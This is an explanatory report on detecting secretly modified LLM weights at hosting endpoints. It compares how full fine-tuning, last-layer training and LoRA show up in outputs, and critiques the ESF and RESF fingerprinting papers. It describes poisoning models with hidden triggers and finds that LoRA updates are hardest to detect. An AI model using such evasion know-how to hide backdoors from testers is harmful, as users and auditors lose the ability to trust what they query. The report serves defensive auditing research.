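# How the scope of fine-tuning affects the detection of modified model weights

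## What counts as a weight modification, and how much of a model can fine-tuning change?

A large language model computes its answers using a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who has the weights can do this, and many people can get them, because many developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights are free to download. Other companies run these models on their own machines and sell access, or post copies. A developer that doesn't publish its weights may still give them to a cloud company for hosting. A user sends text to the host and gets text back, with no direct way to tell whether the answer came from the weights the owner released.

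*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test for altered models, describes two motives for tampering. A host may quietly swap in a compressed or weaker model to save money, or an attacker may fine-tune the model on poisoned examples so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. There is some evidence that hosted models differ from their originals. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a host answers queries) with the Llama weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers. Fine-tuning could cause such a difference, but so could compression or a watermark added to the text.

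Modified weights also circulate as downloads. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of "uncensored" models, which comply with requests that the released versions would refuse, and 8,164 redistributions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. These counts don't measure how often a host passes off such a model as the original.

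### Weights, layers and next-token probabilities

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer holds several matrices (rectangular tables) of weights. Four of them, the query, key, value and output projections, belong to the attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text. The rest belong to the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, another matrix called the output head produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

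The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their natural logarithms, the log probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The host's software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities. Before applying the softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely token more strongly, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. An unmodified model can therefore return different text for two identical queries, and a tester has to separate that variation from the effect of changed weights.

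The RESF paper has the tester choose between two hypotheses. Either the host runs the reference model, which is the trusted original with weights θ₀, or it runs a model with weights θ₀ + Δ, where the update Δ is not zero. The usual measure of update size is the Frobenius or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one weight changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the update has size 0.5.

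Any nonzero Δ counts as a modification, whether it comes from fine-tuning, from quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, or from pruning, which sets some of them to zero. A new system prompt (a standing instruction that the host adds to every query), different sampling settings or different hardware can all change the answers while Δ stays at zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests for any systematic change in a service's output and does not try to identify the cause. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measures how services differ when several hosts offer the same nominal model, but does not claim that they all run the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights.

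### Three scopes of fine-tuning

Scope here means which weights training may change. In full fine-tuning it may change all of them, so the update contains as many numbers as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) complained in *LoRA* that fine-tuning GPT-3 for each new task meant storing another 175 billion numbers. The RESF tables label full fine-tuning "SFT".

Last-layers fine-tuning freezes most of a model's layers and trains only those nearest the output. In the RESF experiments, Hu and colleagues froze everything except the last three layers and labelled the result "Freeze". The number of trained layers is a convention and varies between papers. The LoRA paper includes a GPT-2 comparison that trains the last two layers, while Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, train only the output head. In every version, the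 frozen weights stay exactly the same, and training can change the remaining weights in any way.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the update. For a weight matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, it leaves W₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is a small number such as 4, 8 or 16, and it limits the number of independent directions in which the update can act. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the original. The factor α/*r* scales the update, where α is a constant chosen by the person training the model. Chauvin and colleagues set both α and *r* to 8, which gives a factor of 1. Hou and colleagues set α to 32 and *r* to 16, which gives a factor of 2 and so doubles the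 contribution of the same B and A.

Once training ends, a host can carry out the addition and store W in place of W₀. Hu and colleagues present this merging as an engineering advantage because the merged matrix runs as fast as the original. It also has the same shape, and there is no separate adapter file, so a LoRA modification need not look like an add-on to a tester.

### How many numbers each scope can change

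*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains for one matrix as r(n_in + n_out), where r is the rank and n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output dimensions. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536. The full matrix holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights, so LoRA trains 0.39% as many.

LoRA can change every weight in the matrix, even though it trains only 0.39% as many numbers as the matrix holds. For example, in a rank-1 update to a 3 by 3 matrix, B could be a column holding 1, 2, 3 and A a row holding 2, 1, 1. Their product has the rows (2, 1, 1), (4, 2, 2) and (6, 3, 3). Adding it to the matrix changes all nine entries with six trained numbers, but every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. At rank 8, 65,536 trained numbers can change all 16.8 million weights, but every row of the change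 is a combination of the same eight rows.

This is why "three layers of 32" and "rank 8 in every attention matrix" are different kinds of restriction. The figures below are for a simplified model with 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4096 by 4096 and two feed-forward matrices of 4096 by 16,384. They leave out the output head and other small parts.

| Scope | Numbers that training sets | Share of weights that can move | Limit on how they move |
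|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.44 billion | 100% | None |
| Last three layers | 604 million | 9.4% | None within those layers |
| LoRA, rank 8, all attention matrices | 8.4 million | 33.3% | Eight directions per matrix |

In this example, last-layers fine-tuning trains 72 times as many numbers as LoRA, but LoRA can change more than three times as many weights, spread across every layer. Which method changes more of the model therefore depends on whether one counts the numbers trained or the weights that can change. Neither count determines the size of the update, which also depends on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of steps.

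"LoRA" covers a range of settings. In their GPT-3 example, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on the query and value matrices only, which shrank the stored checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB. Chauvin and colleagues adapted all four attention matrices. LoRA approaches the expressiveness of full fine-tuning as its rank rises and it covers more matrices, so a result for LoRA is specific to the rank, matrices and training recipe used.

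Adapters, another alternative to full fine-tuning, insert small new layers between the old ones. Unlike LoRA's updates, these layers cannot be merged into the original weights, and they slow the model down. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning train extra vectors that the model processes along with the user's text. They leave the original weights frozen, so comparing those weights would reveal no change even though the model's answers change. Hou and colleagues compare prompt-based methods with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but they measure how much of the training data the model memorizes, not whether an outsider can detect the modification. The fine-tuning experiments in RESF, and those by Chauvin and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, include neither adapters nor prompt tuning.

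### What a tester can see

With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the text that comes back. With grey-box access, the tester also sees output probabilities, usually the log probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. With white-box access, the tester has the suspect model's weights, for example from downloading a copy. Many endpoints do not offer grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to the endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, and got a valid answer from 710. When they asked for log probabilities, 164 of these (23%) returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens. Chauvin and colleagues call their method black-box because it needs no weights, but it is grey-box under the narrower definition in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), which reserves "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs alone.

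These labels describe access to the suspect model, but a test may need more access to the reference model. In RESF, for example, the owner uses the original weights to compute fingerprint prompts, which are inputs whose answers shift when the weights change slightly. A trusted third party stores the prompts, and a user with only ordinary text access to the host can then send them. Gao and colleagues' test needs only sampled answers from the reference model.

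### Detection rates, false alarms and ROC AUC

A detector typically gives each model a score, which is higher when the model's answers look less like the reference, and flags every model that scores above some threshold. Suppose three untouched copies score 1, 2 and 4, and three modified ones score 3, 5 and 6. A threshold of 4.5 flags two of the three modified models and none of the untouched ones, so the detection rate is 67% and the false positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 flags all three modified models but also the untouched copy that scored 4, which raises the detection rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 33%.

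ROC AUC scores the detector without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked modified model scores higher than a randomly picked untouched one, with a tie counting as half. The example has nine such pairs. The modified model scores higher in eight of them, and in the ninth it scores 3 against the untouched model's 4. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

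The measures do not convert into one another. Hu and colleagues report RESF's detection and false positive rates at fixed settings, whereas Chauvin and colleagues report AUC and treat 0.9 as good performance. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 may still miss many modified models when the tester allows very few false alarms. Gao and colleagues call the detection rate "power" and the false positive rate "Type-1 error", which they set at 5%. That is a normal choice for a single experiment, but a tester who checked 1,000 unmodified endpoints at that level should expect about 50 false alarms.

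### Tamper detection and ownership fingerprinting

The word "fingerprint" is used for two kinds of test with nearly opposite requirements. A tamper test should detect any change in the weights, however small. An ownership test should detect that a suspect model descends from a protected one, even after someone has fine-tuned or compressed the copy. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an ownership test and evaluates it on five base models and around 700 post-trained or quantized variants, which the test was meant to recognize as descendants. A tamper test would have to flag every one of those variants. Passing an ownership test is therefore no evidence that the weights are unchanged, and ownership tests become less useful for detecting tampering as they get better at recognizing modified copies.

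Results from methods that identify which known model a service is running also need careful interpretation. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) matches a service's answers to the nearest of 115 enrolled checkpoints and names the right one about 81% of the time, but in its experiments the true model is always enrolled. A secretly fine-tuned copy would not be enrolled, and nearest-match identification would still assign it to a known checkpoint, quite possibly the one the host claims to run.

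The same caution applies to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It found that 11 of 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed fingerprint verification with a tool called LLMmap. Chauvin and colleagues point out that LLMmap's designers meant its queries to be sensitive to large changes in a model and insensitive to small ones. The failures are therefore decent evidence that those endpoints were serving a different model altogether, though Zhang and colleagues rightly call this evidence supportive rather than conclusive. But the endpoints that passed could still have been running a lightly fine-tuned version of the right model.

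## How does a change in the weights show up in a model's outputs?

A tester without access to the suspect weights has to infer a change from the model's answers. A weight update shifts the logits, which changes the token probabilities, and the host's software then samples tokens from those probabilities. The effect can shrink or disappear at any of these steps. The scope of fine-tuning matters mainly at the first step, because it limits which updates are possible.

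### From the update to the sampled token

A small update Δ to the weights changes the logits by approximately JΔ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one weight. J depends on the prompt, so the same update can change the logits a lot on one prompt and barely at all on another.

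The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 0.1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an update to the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, raises only the second logit, by 0.1, the second token's probability rises from 24.5% to 26.4%, while the first token's falls from 66.5% to 64.9% and the third's from 9.0% to 8.8%.

A tester who sees only text has to detect that 1.9-point rise from random draws. In 100 draws, the second token's share typically varies by about 4.3 points by chance, which is enough to hide the rise. In 10,000 draws, it varies by about 0.43 points, so the rise is easy to see. Access to output probabilities removes this sampling noise, but Chauvin and colleagues found that log probabilities usually vary between identical queries, although averaging them still let a tester detect a single step of fine-tuning.

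### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the original probabilities p₀ and the modified probabilities p₁ are:

KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(y) · log [p₀(y) / p₁(y)]

The sum runs over all tokens y. KL is zero when the two distributions match. It equals the average evidence that one draw from the original model provides against the modified one, which is 0.00094 in the example. Evidence from independent draws adds up, so 1,000 draws give about 0.94, or odds of roughly 2.6 to 1.

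In RESF, Hu and colleagues justify this measure with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best possible test between two fully specified hypotheses. They then approximate KL for a small update:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀF(x)Δ

The error is of the order of the update size cubed. F(x) is the Fisher information matrix for prompt x, with one row and one column for every weight. The entry for weights i and j is the product of the slopes of a token's log probability with respect to each of the two weights, averaged over the tokens that the model might produce. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) treats this matrix as giving each weight an "importance" in proportion to its effect on the predictions. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) gives a more statistical reading, in which Fisher information measures how much a sample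 reveals about an unknown parameter.

The off-diagonal entries also matter because they show whether changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose a toy model has two tokens with equal logits, and each logit is set directly by its own weight. Its Fisher matrix has the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a KL of zero. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.005, even though both updates have the same size and change the same weights.

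For a fixed direction, the size of the update still strongly affects the KL. Because Δ appears twice in the formula, doubling the update roughly quadruples the KL. In the three-token example, raising the second logit by 0.2 instead of 0.1 increases the KL from 0.00094 to 0.0038. An update half as large therefore needs about four times as many draws to detect, and anyone who compares scopes without accounting for update size can easily confuse the effect of size with the effect of scope.

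The modifier chooses Δ and the tester chooses x. *VerIDeep* (2018) used the term "sensitive samples" for inputs that react strongly to small parameter changes, before the idea of looking for such inputs was applied to language models. Since a tester does not know Δ, Hu and colleagues look for prompts where the trace of F(x), the sum of its diagonal entries, is large. Computing the trace directly takes a lot of computation, so they maximize a lower bound on it, based on how quickly the entropy (the unpredictability) of the next token changes with the weights.

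The trace adds up sensitivity over all the weights, including any that the modifier left frozen. A prompt can therefore have a large trace even when an update confined to a few matrices has little effect on the model's output for that prompt. Sensitivity can also be very uneven across the weights. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) found the highest Fisher scores in a small fraction of the parameters of BERT, an older language model.

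Hu and colleagues also state that tampering of a given size, if it is small enough, must lower the probability of the expected token by at least a certain amount, and that this minimum drop is larger for more sensitive prompts. But their proof assumes the update points in the direction that lowers this probability fastest. An update at right angles to that direction has no first-order effect on the probability, so the guarantee does not cover every update of that size.

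### Signal and noise in the sampled answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, add the effect of random sampling. They write the update as εh, where ε is its size and h is a direction of length one, and they derive a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) hᵀJᵀΣJh

Here τ is the temperature, and Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a one-hot token sampled from the model's probabilities p. The vector Jh is the change in each logit per unit of update. The product (Jh)ᵀΣ(Jh) is the variance of those changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability.

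In the three-token example, only the second logit moves, and the variance is 0.245 × 0.755, or about 0.185. With two tokens at 99.9% and 0.1%, the same movement in the less likely token's logit would give a variance of only 0.001. With two equally likely tokens, it would be 0.25. So a real shift in the logits can go undetected on a prompt that the model answers with near certainty. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues base their test on prompts where the top tokens are nearly tied, which they call border inputs.

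This formula and the KL approximation describe the same thing. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) writes the Fisher matrix as the average of JᵀΣJ over inputs, so for a single prompt at temperature 1, ε²SNR² equals ΔᵀFΔ, or about twice the KL. (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use the letter F for a version of Σ, which is the inverse of the Fisher information of the output distribution. Their F is not the F(x) above.)

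They also prove that, for small changes, this one quantity determines how well the best possible test can do. With n draws and a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of missing the change approaches the chance that a standard normal variable falls below

1.645 − √(n · ε² · SNR²)

To miss only 5% of such changes, the tester needs n · ε² · SNR² to reach about 10.8. In the example, ε²SNR² is 0.00185, so the best test needs roughly 5,900 draws. That test uses the exact original and modified probabilities. A real tester does not know the modified probabilities, so needs more draws on the same prompt or a better prompt. The theorem covers only independent draws of the first output token from a single prompt.

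### Where each scope enters the calculation

Let r be the list of numbers that the output head receives, which is the model's final internal representation of the prompt. With head weights W and an optional constant b₀ for each token, the logits are z = Wr + b₀. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use this to split the Jacobian into a part for the weights before the head and a part for the head itself. The shift in the logits is then approximately

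W · J_r · Δ_pre + ΔW · r + Δb₀

The first term covers all updates to weights that come before the head. J_r is the rate at which r changes with those weights, and the head converts the change in r into a change in logits. The other terms cover changes to the head itself, which act on r directly.

Full fine-tuning can contribute to all of these terms. Training the head alone, as Hou and colleagues do, leaves out the first. Training the last three transformer layers with a frozen head, or adding LoRA to the attention matrices, contributes only to the first. Freezing weights sets their entries in Δ to zero, which confines the update to a subspace of all possible updates. LoRA's possible updates form a subspace only if A stays fixed while B trains. When both train, the possible updates form a curved set, because the sum of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16.

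How easy an update is to detect depends on the value of ΔᵀF(x)Δ for the update that training actually reaches. A narrower scope does not automatically make this value smaller, because the restriction can steer training toward sensitive directions as well as away from them. Full fine-tuning could also, in principle, produce any update that LoRA or last-layers fine-tuning can. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) applies the same quadratic formula to LoRA and head-only updates, though for a different type of generative model.

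The split also shows that the proof of one general result doesn't cover models fine-tuned with a frozen head. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues show that at a border input, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost every update direction. The "almost every" part of their proof relies on the head's part of the Jacobian. If the head is frozen, all the available updates lie in a set of measure zero, and a result about almost every direction may exclude all of them. The result probably still holds for most such updates, because the earlier layers also affect the tied logits, but proving this would take a separate argument about the first term.

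### A low-rank update that one prompt misses

A tiny output head shows how a change in the weights can have no effect on the output for a given prompt. Suppose the head takes two numbers as input and produces logits for three tokens. A rank-one update has the form ΔW = b aᵀ, where a is a direction in the input space and b sets how far each logit moves. Let a = (0.8, −0.6) and b = (0, 0.02, 0). The update changes only the second row of the head, by (0.016, −0.012), and its size is 0.02.

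For a prompt that produces r = (3, 4), the product a·r is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The update leaves every logit unchanged, so neither more samples nor access to the output probabilities would reveal it. Another prompt produces r' = (4, −3), which has the same length as r but a different direction. The product a·r' is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the second logit rises by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the original logits for that prompt were 2, 1 and 0, this is the same shift as in the example above.

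A rank-8 update changes a matrix's output for every input except those at right angles to all eight of the update's input directions. If the matrix takes inputs with 4,096 dimensions, the unaffected inputs form a subspace of 4,088 dimensions. A randomly chosen input falls outside that subspace with probability 1, so the update changes its output.

In a deep network, a change to the weights is even less likely to leave the output exactly the same. In the simplified 32-layer model described earlier, LoRA at rank 8 on all four attention matrices adds 128 separate updates. For none of them to have any effect, the activations would have to satisfy 1,024 equations at each token position. The effects of different updates could also cancel each other, but an exact cancellation at the output would be a coincidence. Once one layer's output changes, the later layers also receive different inputs.

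The model's structure can sometimes prevent a change in the weights from affecting the output. If a prompt occupies only one token position, attention can draw only on that position, so changes to the query and key matrices cannot affect the first output token. This case is rare in practice because chat services usually add their own tokens to each prompt. Much more often, the output does shift, but too little for the tester's sample to reveal it.

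### What rank changes when the update size is equal

At equal update size, low-rank updates are on average no harder to detect than higher-rank ones, even though they act in fewer directions. The following derivation is not from the cited papers and uses only standard linear algebra.

Take one matrix update ΔW and an input r with n entries. The squared shift in the matrix's output is rᵀΔWᵀΔWr. Suppose that r has a fixed length but is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared length then splits evenly, on average, among the n directions, so the average of rrᵀ is ‖r‖²/n times the identity matrix. Substituting this into the squared shift gives

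average of ‖ΔWr‖² = ‖ΔW‖² · ‖r‖² / n

The update's rank does not appear. We can check this directly with the small output head. The rank-two update in the table changes the second row by (0.01414, 0) and the third by (0, 0.01414), so its size is also 0.02.

| Update | Squared shift at (3, 4) | Squared shift at (4, −3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Rank two | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

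The rank-one update affects only one of the two prompts, while the rank-two update spreads its effect evenly across both. The same pattern holds in larger matrices. The next table is for a matrix with 4,096 inputs and assumes that the update is equally strong in all of its directions.

| Rank | Standard deviation of squared shift, relative to its average | Inputs below a tenth of the average | Inputs above twice the average |
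|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.08% | 4.2% |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Whether this spread helps the tester depends on how large a shift the test can detect. If the test can detect a tenth of the average squared shift, a single random input misses the rank-one update 25% of the time and never misses the evenly spread full-rank one. With five independent inputs, the miss rate for rank one falls to about 0.1%. If the test needs twice the average squared shift, it never detects the full-rank update, while five inputs catch the rank-one update about 57% of the time. At the lower threshold, most of the difference in miss rates disappears by rank 8, a common LoRA setting.

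The calculation covers only one matrix, but in a full model the shift passes through many more layers. Real full-rank updates also act more strongly in some directions than others, so their effects vary more between prompts than the last row suggests.

The weakest part of the argument in *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the assumption that the representations just before the output head are spread roughly equally in all directions, which the paper supports by citing earlier work on normalization. If some directions are more common than others, the average shift depends on whether the update lines up with the common ones. Two updates of equal size can then have different average effects, though rank alone still doesn't determine the average shift.

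### Do all layers respond to the same prompts?

A defender who chooses fingerprint prompts before knowing which layers a modifier will change would like prompts that react to changes anywhere in the network. Bai and colleagues argue that such prompts exist. They define the sensitivity of layer i to prompt x, written Sᵢ(x), as the Frobenius norm of the output's gradient with respect to that layer's weights. For any two layers i and j, they then state that there are positive constants, the same for every prompt, such that

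C_min · Sⱼ(x) ≤ Sᵢ(x) ≤ C_max · Sⱼ(x)

They conclude that raising one layer's sensitivity raises that of the others, so they can optimize prompts for the last layer alone. The sensitivity there is √d times the length of the layer's input vector, where d is the number of outputs. This cut the time to generate a prompt by 71.5% on average, compared with using the gradients of all layers.

The proposition rests on three assumptions:

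- The slope of each activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) stays between two positive limits.
- Each weight matrix stretches or shrinks every vector by a factor between two positive limits.
- The normalization step after each block also preserves the size of its input, up to positive factors.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can fail for SwiGLU, a common activation function, but argue that this rarely matters. The second looks harder to defend. A feed-forward matrix that takes 16,384 inputs and produces 4,096 outputs must send some nonzero vectors to zero, so it has no positive lower limit. Normalization removes most of the information about its input's scale, which pushes the lower limit in the third assumption close to zero. The proof also treats the network as a plain chain of layers, while real transformers have residual connections, which add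 each layer's input to its output.

Even where the assumptions hold, the constants may be too loose to be useful. In the proof, they include the smallest and largest per-layer factors, raised to a power that grows with the number of later layers. Suppose each layer of a 32-layer model multiplies a signal by between 0.9 and 1.1. For the first layer the power is 30, so the limits are about 0.04 and 17, a 410-fold range even before the remaining constants are included. The inequality bounds the sensitivities, but one layer's could double while another's halved within that range, so it does not guarantee that they rise and fall together.

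The experimental check is more encouraging, but it covers only one optimization on one small model. Bai and colleagues optimized a prompt for last-layer sensitivity over 1,000 steps on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They plotted normalized gradient norms labelled as the last one, two, three and all layers, and the curves followed the same trend. The labels appear to refer to cumulative groups of layers. If so, every curve includes the last layer, whose sensitivity the optimization was directly increasing, so some agreement was inevitable.

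Bai and colleagues tested the shortcut further in a second experiment in the same paper. They used five models whose last three layers they had fine-tuned on poisoned data, and compared prompts optimized for the last layer with prompts optimized for all layers. With a single prompt, all-layer optimization detected 62.2% of the modifications to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and last-layer optimization detected 47.6%. All-layer optimization also did better on the other four models, by 2.2 to 9.4 percentage points. If the sensitivities were strictly proportional, both methods should have favoured the same prompts. With five prompts, the gap on Qwen-2.5-0.5B shrank to 100% against 99.6%, so the approximation seems good enough for that use.

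Whether a more sensitive prompt is better at detecting a change depends on the kind of update. Bai and colleagues model tampering as isotropic random noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. For such noise, a more sensitive prompt produces a larger logit shift on average. For any given update, the sensitivity times the update size is an upper limit on the shift, but they claim in their proof that it is a lower limit, up to a small error. In the rank-one example, this product is √3 × 5 × 0.02, or about 0.17, for both prompts, while the true shifts are 0 and 0.1.

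Fine-tuning changes weights in directions that depend on the training data, rather than evenly in all directions. For a single training example, the gradient for a matrix such as the output head is the product of two vectors: the error in the model's prediction and the input to the matrix. One plain gradient step on text with head input (4, −3) therefore produces an update with input direction (0.8, −0.6), the direction in the example. The update affects other prompts in proportion to how closely their head inputs align with that direction, so it has no effect at (3, 4), which is perpendicular to it. Training on thousands of examples mixes many such directions, and common optimizers rescale the steps, but the update still reflects the training data. A prompt chosen for high overall sensitivity may therefore be worse at detecting a particular fine-tune than an ordinary prompt that resembles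 its training data.

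## Which kind of fine-tuning is hardest to detect from text answers?

Two papers measure how often a tester who sees only text detects each scope of fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues introduced ESF (Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting) in July 2025, and Hu and colleagues introduced RESF (Regularized Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting) that November. In RESF, LoRA was the hardest to detect on every model. In ESF, LoRA and last-layers fine-tuning were equally hard on average, and which was harder varied with the model. Full fine-tuning was the easiest to detect on every model in both papers. The same two researchers led both projects, so RESF is not an independent check on ESF.

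### How ESF tests a model

ESF uses prompts that produce a large vector just before the output head, since changes to the weights should then have larger effects on the logits. Bai and colleagues start with randomly chosen inputs and use gradient ascent to adjust them repeatedly in the direction that lengthens this vector. For each model, they make 2,500 prompts and keep the 500 most sensitive. They then record the 50 tokens the reference model is most likely to produce first for each prompt.

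To test a host, a user sends one of these prompts and checks whether the first token of the answer is among the recorded 50. If it is not, ESF flags the model. When the user sends several prompts, one unexpected token is enough.

A host running the unmodified model and sampling only from its 50 most likely tokens should never set off this alarm, except because of small numerical differences between machines, but sampling from more tokens can set it off. When Bai and colleagues sampled from the top 100 tokens of the unmodified Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 11.2% of single-prompt tests gave a false alarm. The tokens ranked 51st to 100th must therefore carry roughly a tenth of the probability, so ESF's prompts spread the probability over many tokens.

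### How RESF tests a model

RESF favours prompts where the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Hu and colleagues choose prompts that maximize

J(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x)

Here H(x) is the entropy of the next token, S(x) measures sensitivity as the length of the gradient of H(x) with respect to the weights, and λ sets the strength of the entropy penalty. The penalty is meant to reduce false alarms, because an unmodified model gives more varied answers when its entropy is high.

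The formal argument for the penalty contains an error. Hu and colleagues claim that an unmodified model gives a token other than its most likely one with a probability of at most H(x) divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50% and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The entropy is 0.69 and the claimed limit is 0.69/11.9, or about 6%, but the true probability is 50%. H(x) on its own is a valid upper limit, so low entropy still limits the variation, but about twelve times less tightly than they claim.

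The search for each prompt first optimizes a sequence of continuous vectors for 500 steps, then takes 200 steps to turn them into real tokens while preserving as much of the sensitivity as possible. Hu and colleagues made 100 prompts per model. For each prompt, they recorded every next token with a probability above 1% at a temperature of 0.7.

During a test, the user sends the same prompt up to 100 times and applies two checks to the answers. The support check looks for tokens outside the recorded list. If the reference model gives those tokens a total probability of p_out, the check flags the model when one of them appears within the first

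N_E = ⌈log(1 − α_E) / log(1 − p_out)⌉

queries, where α_E is the false alarm rate that the tester accepts for this check. Hu and colleagues set it to 1%. With p_out at 0.1%, N_E is 11, so an unrecorded token in the first 11 answers counts as evidence of tampering, while one that first appears in the 50th does not.

The shape check compares how often each recorded token appears with how often it should appear. A host may legitimately use a lower temperature than the one in the recording, so the check first fits a temperature to the answers. Lowering the temperature raises every recorded probability pᵢ to a power β of at least 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. This can make common tokens more common, but it cannot change how the tokens rank by probability.

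Suppose three tokens have recorded probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and 100 queries return them 80, 5 and 15 times. The second and third tokens have swapped frequencies, which a change in temperature cannot cause. The best fit is β = 1, with expected counts of 80, 15 and 5. Pearson's chi-squared statistic sums the squared differences, each divided by the expected count, giving 0 + 100/15 + 100/5, or 26.7. RESF repeats this test after every query from the 30th to the 100th and divides its 5% false alarm allowance by those 71 tests. For three recorded tokens, this gives a threshold of about 14.5, so RESF would flag this model.

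The same number of fingerprints can therefore require many more queries in RESF than in ESF. One fingerprint takes one query in ESF and up to 100 in RESF, so five take 5 queries in ESF and up to 500 in RESF, although RESF stops early if either check raises an alarm.

### The models and how they were modified

Both papers use Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3-8B and a 7B Mistral model. The researchers fine-tuned each model for one epoch (a single pass) on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The examples were either all clean or included 500 with a trigger paired with a specific wrong answer. For each dataset, the researchers compared full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of the last three layers, and LoRA.

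Bai and colleagues trained ten modified models for each type of tampering, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 1. Hu and colleagues do not report their learning rate, and neither paper reports the LoRA rank. In both papers, models that differ in the scope of fine-tuning could therefore also differ in how much their weights changed.

### Detection rates with one fingerprint

The table gives the percentage of tests in which one fingerprint detected the change.

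| Model and data | ESF: full | ESF: last three | ESF: LoRA | RESF: full | RESF: last three | RESF: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, clean | 95.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 78.79 | 59.09 | 37.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, poisoned | 92.2 | 47.6 | 75.0 | 89.40 | 62.12 | 42.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, clean | 97.8 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 80.30 | 72.73 | 37.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, poisoned | 98.6 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 84.15 | 72.73 | 35.76 |
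| LLaMA-3.2-1B, clean | 98.2 | 81.4 | 65.6 | 87.72 | 73.41 | 64.12 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, poisoned | 98.6 | 82.4 | 66.0 | 88.42 | 73.76 | 54.97 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, clean | 100 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 81.82 | 50.35 | 39.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, poisoned | 100 | 95.8 | 86.6 | 75.76 | 58.58 | 34.85 |
| Mistral 7B, clean | 72.0 | 55.4 | 64.2 | 75.27 | 70.35 | 32.01 |
| Mistral 7B, poisoned | 76.4 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 76.55 | 70.36 | 42.06 |
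| Average | 92.9 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 81.8 | 66.3 | 42.0 |

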